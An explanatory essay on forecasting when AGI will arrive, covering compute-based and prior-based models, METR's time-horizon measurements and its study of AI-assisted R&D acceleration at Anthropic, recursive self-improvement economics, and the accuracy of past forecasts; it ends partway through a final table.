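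She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that nobody had yet trained. A rise of 30% a year means halving about every 32 months, while the rate that Epoch AI measured means halving every seven or eight. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

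In a simple calculation, the error shifts the forecast by about ten years. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Counting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, by 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold in 12 years, by 2032. The calculation assumes constant growth, which no company's budget can sustain for long, but more careful modelling shows a similar shift. In 2023 Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI also speeds up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030.

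Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to a date that early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, thought it overconfident because she had entered single values for important rates of progress instead of ranges. If she had used a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress, the model would have given the early dates a much higher probability.

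Alexander's conclusion that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible is too strong, because experts on the LEAP panel still had a conditional median of 2050 a few months after he wrote, admittedly for a demanding definition of AGI. His critic goes further and declares Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right, but it is too early in 2026 to judge a forecast centred on 2055. Cotra's growth rate has proved wrong, but her estimate of how much computation is enough remains mostly untested, except at the low end. Present models can already do most tasks that take a person a few seconds, and they have not transformed the world, so Alexander rules out the version of the brain anchor that requires the least computation. This pushes the date later, though he finds that removing the extreme anchors at both ends barely changes the result.

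They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's change of method has already happened. Since about 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them use more computation on each answer as well as in training. The critic counts this as the kind of development that a forecast of training costs would miss. Alexander thinks it is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

### Counting the failures since 1956

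*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) forecasts AGI without estimating how much computation it needs. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is by a given year.

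Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if you begin in complete ignorance and see n attempts fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt at AGI, the chance of success is 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule applied in 1956, before any failures, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

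Davidson addresses this by choosing a more sensible starting point. He calls the chance of success in the first year the first-trial probability, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n).

Take his central value, f = 1/300, and count 70 failed years from 1956 to 2026. The chance of success in 2027 is 1/370, so the chance of failure is 369/370. If 2027 fails, the chance of failure in 2028 is 370/371, and the series continues to 442/443 in 2100. Multiply these 74 fractions together and nearly everything cancels, leaving 369/443. That is the chance of failing every year until 2100. The chance of success is the remainder, 74/443, or about 17%. For k years to come, the general formula is:

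chance of success = k / (1/f − 1 + n + k)

The result depends heavily on f. Davidson favours values between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. With 70 failed years, the formula gives:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3000 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 30% |
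| 1/50 | 17% | 38% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% | 51% |

The 70 years of failure lower the forecast surprisingly little. With f = 1/300, someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 20% chance within the next 74 years, and the failures since then have lowered that 74-year chance only to 17%. The formula suggests that AI researchers' unfulfilled promises of AGI since the 1950s, which people sometimes cite as a reason not to expect it soon, are weak evidence. Anyone who believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries should still believe it, but because of that original belief rather than the failures.

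Davidson estimates f by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. One comparison is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. He also compares AGI with inventions that transformed work and society, which are rare. He calls all his arguments for particular values of f "fairly weak" and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

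Years are also a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tries counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems, as a trial. This raises the near-term chance because both have been growing quickly. When computing power doubles every six months, one year contains as many doublings as four years did when it doubled every two years. With his central settings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting computing power. If he also uses a high f and starts the count in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, the figures rise to 12%, 25% and 28%.

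His overall forecast gives 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. It puts the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favourable settings give 5% by 2100 and more favourable ones 35%. For this forecast, the rapid growth in computing since 2020 means more trials in the coming years but also more trials that have already failed.

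One reader, commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI is, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of separate attempts with a constant chance of success. To see how much this matters, he compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave a much lower chance of success in the early decades, but after a few decades their results came within a factor of two of his. The choice of f is a bigger weakness, since the range he favours changes the estimate for 2100 by a factor of about five.

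### 80% or 20%?

Two people might have different information for estimating when a digger will reach water. One knows only that the hole is 70 metres deep and still dry. The other has a geologist's report that there is water between 80 and 300 metres down, and can see that the digging is getting faster. The first can never be confident of success by any particular date, while the second will be almost certain of it by the time the hole is 300 metres deep, provided the geologist is right.

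Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do and any estimate of how much work remains, so his formula gives 17% whether the best AI of 2026 can only play draughts or can write most of a company's software. Cotra estimated the remaining work by comparing AI systems with brains. She left out the decades of failure and did not model shortages of other inputs besides computing power, such as training data or good ideas. Cotra forecast transformative AI and Davidson forecast AGI, but most people would expect the two to arrive close enough together that this difference explains little of the fourfold gap.

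The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson meant his as a starting point for people to adjust in light of other evidence. Moving from a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) requires evidence that is 16 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. That is stronger evidence than a calculation involving nematodes can easily provide. Reaching 50% requires evidence only four times as likely, and AI progress since 2021 could plausibly be enough by itself.

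A government may not need to move that far. Suppose it would build institutions now if the chance of AGI by 2050, again a rough deadline, were at least 10%. The formula with f = 1/300 gives 6%, so the government should wait. Davidson's overall forecast, interpolated linearly between 2036 and 2100, gives slightly more than 10%, which narrowly favours building. So even an estimate that ignores everything AI systems have achieved is close to the threshold.

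Karnofsky weighed both calculations in 2021, along with the 2016 survey of AI researchers. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He meant AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He found Cotra's method the most informative and suspected that it erred towards late dates, but he preferred to be cautious. He gave the survey less credit, noting in *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* (2021) that its results were broadly in line with his own view but that there were signs the respondents had not thought very hard.

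The opinions of Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky are not independent, because all three worked at Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was co-chief executive, and his synthesis relied on the other two. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and they want outside institutions to test such models as rigorously as scientists test climate models. Davidson's later work suggests that he has moved a long way from forecasting by counting years of failed attempts. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a 2026 article arguing that shortages of data will slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, but will not prevent one.

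## What measured progress in 2026 implies about the date

Davidson counted failed years and deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. Researchers now measure that, at least for software work, and have begun to measure how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The 2026 results are a good reason to raise estimates of the chance of AGI in the next decade or so, but they make much less difference to estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2100.

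### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people with relevant expertise on a suite of more than a hundred software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model with tools for writing and running code. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of the time nearly always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours.

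METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 1 hour and b = 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take a person, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time. It will fail at about half of such tasks.

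The table gives METR's 50% horizons for several leading models. OpenAI makes the GPT models and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
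| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The more recent of them are probably a little high, because METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. The last figure worth taking at face value is therefore the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview means only that the tasks were too easy to measure its limit. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%, so small choices in the fitting can change the estimate a lot. The longest tasks are also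 the least carefully timed. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate.

METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for that since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a doubling time of roughly four months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

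Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. The horizon in the table doubled about every 3.3 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, but every 4.6 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The mix of tasks also matters, and METR added long tasks and dropped flawed ones between the two versions of its task set.

### From 16 hours to a month

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. Going from 16 hours to a year takes about seven. The table counts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

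| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 20 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (mid-2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (early 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

The starting point could be wrong, since 16 hours is a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated Mythos Preview's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The estimate was 87 hours, less than one doubling short of a month. If that were right, the month-long horizon would have arrived by the summer of 2026. If 12 hours were still the right figure in March, the month-long horizon would arrive about 15 months after that, at a four-month doubling. Mythos Preview was also a single model,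 and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether a one-off jump in computing power explains its result.

The doubling also has to continue. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could expand this quickly while it took up a small part of their computing budgets, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The same post nevertheless says the current rate suggests AGI within a median of three years.

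A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. With b = 1 in the formula, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so going from 50% to 80% success on month-long work would take two more doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate. Going from 50% to 99% would take more than two years. The true delay depends on b, and METR has too few long tasks to estimate b precisely for the newest models.

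AGI has to match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, so even an accurate forecast of month-long software tasks would not be a forecast of AGI. Most of what an office manager does in a month, for example, is harder to score than a program that can be run against tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend was only weak evidence about when AGI would arrive. The measurements of software ability are also uncertain because, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the original suite, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. The extrapolation is best read as a forecast that AI will do long, checkable software projects by about 2028 if the trend lasts.

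### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Such projects include much of the work of building AI, so the trend could accelerate itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study yet of whether this has begun. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

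Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The staff's range is wider because it also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

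METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old pace.

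Humans still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, but METR saw signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

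Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half alone, perhaps because the researchers are waiting for experiments to run, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate and still be compatible with METR's estimate.

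Measures of code output have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a July note, summarised in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do. An earlier claim of a fourfold gain met more resistance. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

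### How firm is the doubling?

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

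The estimate varies with the method even in the public part. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories. One explanation is that Anthropic started slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic gained 10 points a year on some index until late 2025, while a typical laboratory gained 14, and that Anthropic now gains 19. Its pace has risen 1.9 times, but it is only 1.4 times the typical earlier pace. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The date of AGI depends more on the pace of the whole field than on one company's improvement on its own past, so 1.4 is at least as relevant as 1.9.

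Data from unreleased models, however, suggests that progress is speeding up. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They do make it less plausible, but a year of data from one company is not enough to show whether the faster pace will last.

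Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. Its August risk report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and the company thought a Figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast from computing power and now works at METR, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration"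 threshold in its safety policy.

Some of METR's other doubts suggest it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects. But the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which are also the easiest to train on, and METR is less sure that progress on broader and vaguer work has sped up. AGI depends on that work, so the doubling should bring forward the forecast date for AGI by less than the date for better coding.

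### When a loop sustains itself

People have worried for decades about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. In the extreme version, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their successors without human help. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, such automation compresses many years of progress into months. Under other conditions, the loop merely boosts progress and then fades.

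*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better AI gets 1% more research done, and that 1% more research makes the next AI 0.5% better. The product is 0.5, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, then 0.125%, and the total approaches 2%. The loop doubles the initial improvement, but it cannot sustain progress without new people, chips or ideas from outside.

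With a product of r below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the initial improvement:

| Product of elasticities | What 1% of outside progress becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 or more | Each round is at least as large as the last, so there is no limit |

In this simple model, a product of 0.5 would double the pace, so METR's finding does not show that the loop at Anthropic sustains itself. A back-of-the-envelope calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is currently too weak for the loop to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The strengthening matters because, as the table shows, raising the product from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the total by half, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the total.

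The product can fall because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work, and because experiments need computing power that clever software cannot entirely replace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that growing difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. In its model, speed is a poor test of self-amplification, because progress can be fast without amplifying itself and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

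In the same model, an industry can become self-amplifying even when no single company is, because improvements spread between companies. This somewhat supports McCandlish's defence of the redactions, but it also means a study of Anthropic alone could miss part of the effect.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders cannot tell how close any bottleneck might be.

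Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more computing power. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, and he leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the market.

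A loop could also sustain itself without improving the skills AGI requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. A company might automate most of its own research and still sell models that are bad at running an office. Very capable automated researchers would presumably then work on that problem, but they would need data on office work, where feedback is slow.

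### Dates from forecasters and company leaders

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz judges that the doubling at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

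A simpler calculation gives a later date. In February 2026, before Anthropic's acceleration became public, Kwa reduced the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to eight parameters. The reduced model projected that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Neither 2027 nor 2032 is a date for AGI as the LEAP panel defines it, because automating AI research is a smaller job than outperforming strong professionals in every office occupation.

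Leaders of AI companies mostly give dates for the smaller job too. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward building an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to the financial site Futu. Anthropic expects that, if the trend in time horizons holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

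These people know more than outside forecasters about unreleased models, but they also benefit from being believed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors will pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself. But a high estimate of acceleration can also attract regulators and trigger a company's own safety commitments, and Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than METR's. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but takes no payment from them. Its estimate deserves more weight than the dates these people give, although Anthropic chose what the public could see.

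### What the evidence changes

The LEAP panel's medians from spring 2026 imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, a 60% chance that it arrives between then and 2100, and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. The panel had already seen the rise in time horizons, so only later news should change its forecast. If that news is 1.5 times as likely when AGI is coming by 2039 as when it isn't, updating the forecast means multiplying the first probability by 1.5 and then rescaling all three to total 100%. The table shows the results for this case and for news that is three times as likely.

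| Forecast | AGI by 2039 | AGI from 2040 to 2100 | Neither | AGI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel medians, spring 2026 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| News 1.5 times as likely | 27% | 55% | 18% | 82% |
| News 3 times as likely | 43% | 43% | 14% | 86% |

Even the stronger evidence raises the chance of AGI before 2100 by only six percentage points, though it more than doubles the chance by 2039. Most of the probability it adds to the early years is moved from later in the century. A forecaster who already thought AGI would probably arrive by 2100 learns mainly that it may come sooner.

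The factor of 1.5 seems more accurate than the factor of 3. Even if AGI takes until 2060, one company could easily double its pace on checkable tasks in a single year, particularly if the figure for the wider field is nearer 1.4. A factor of 3 would be easier to defend if other laboratories reported the same doubling, or if work that is hard to score also sped up.

Even a modest update can change a decision. Suppose a government that waited could be ready by 2039, and it thinks being late is three times as harmful as being early. It should then build institutions now if the chance of AGI by 2039 is above 25%. It would have waited under the panel's estimate of 20%, but should build under the updated estimate of 27%. A government with a threshold of 10% should have started already, and one with a threshold of 50% should still wait.

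## Past forecasts, and arguments that AGI is far off or impossible

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without it. Recent forecasts of what AI systems would achieve within a few years have mostly underestimated progress. Both records affect how much weight the figures for 2050 and 2100 deserve, as do arguments that AGI will take far longer than the surveys suggest or that nobody can build it.

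### Dates that came and went

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a talk that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting were basically predicting AGI, or something near it, from a few months' work. He contrasted them with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed in 1965 that AI had nearly reached its limits. That same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

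*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He included dates for partial AI or superintelligence without adjusting them. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

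The study also tested two old jokes about forecasters. The first is that AI experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. About a third of "expert" predictions and 39% of the others were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

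Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. This finding, the best known from their study, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil appears among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and Sarma and colleagues still repeat the finding.

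Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Futurists and people who work specifically on AGI seem most likely to predict that it is about twenty years away, though the groups are small. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants from the AGI conference similarly gave earlier dates than highly cited AI researchers did.

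Because AGI does not exist yet, the only forecasts that can have failed so far are those that named too early a date. Their failure therefore doesn't show that forecasts of AGI always come too early. A forecast of 2300 made in 1970 may prove as wrong as Simon's, but nobody can know yet. People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusually bold. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, his results suggested that most did not expect human-level AI within forty years. Forecasts have also moved in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reviews 19 surveys going back to 1972 and finds that dates had moved later since 2016. They moved sharply earlier after ChatGPT was released.

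### Results that arrived early

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a better test, because its organisers asked precise questions and recorded probabilities. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

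| Result since achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together, so it is fairer to count this as one large mistake than as four. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to capture between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

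Members of the LEAP panel have made similar errors. Late in 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems. Earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five, a smaller advance than reaching the 2030 forecast five years early suggests.

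In wave 8, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. That passed the public's figure and came close to the other two, with more than seven months of 2026 left.

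Some forecasters did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
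| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. People who expected rapid progress were roughly right about one year of benchmark scores but still underestimated revenue by almost half.

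### From next year's scores to AGI

The 2025 forecasts give little reason to think that the people who predicted the benchmarks best will also be best at predicting AGI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

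The tournament's results are no more helpful. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy had no clear connection with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. The two groups' forecasts of AGI had been far apart. Hadshar, who wrote them up with the institute, gives the median chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030 as 1% among superforecasters and 9% among domain experts, though only five domain experts answered that question. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which is some reason to doubt their 1% but doesn't show what the figure should have been.

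AGI is hard to forecast in large part because forecasters get so little feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year, whereas AGI will arrive at most once. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn the outcome, and badly when the event is unique. They also distinguish progress by "grind", which mostly takes work of a known kind, from progress by "insight", which needs a new idea. A manager can estimate how long a bridge will take to build, but nobody can say when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century.

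*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report of the first AI Impacts survey, is more hopeful about forecasting. It argues that although single breakthroughs are hard to predict, long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and that averaging many people's forecasts reduces error. The tournament supported both points. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and a simple program that extended current trends also did better than individuals. To forecast AGI from a trend, however, somebody has to decide where on the trend line it lies.

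### A wider forecast is not a later one

When forecasters have erred in both directions, the proper response is to spread the probability over a wider range of dates, which can raise the probability given to early arrival. People who hear about forecasters' poor record often conclude instead that AGI must be further away than forecasters think. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities form a bell curve centred on 2055. The table shows what happens if she doubles its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

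| Standard deviation | AGI by 2039 | AGI by 2055 | AGI after 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 50% | 1% |
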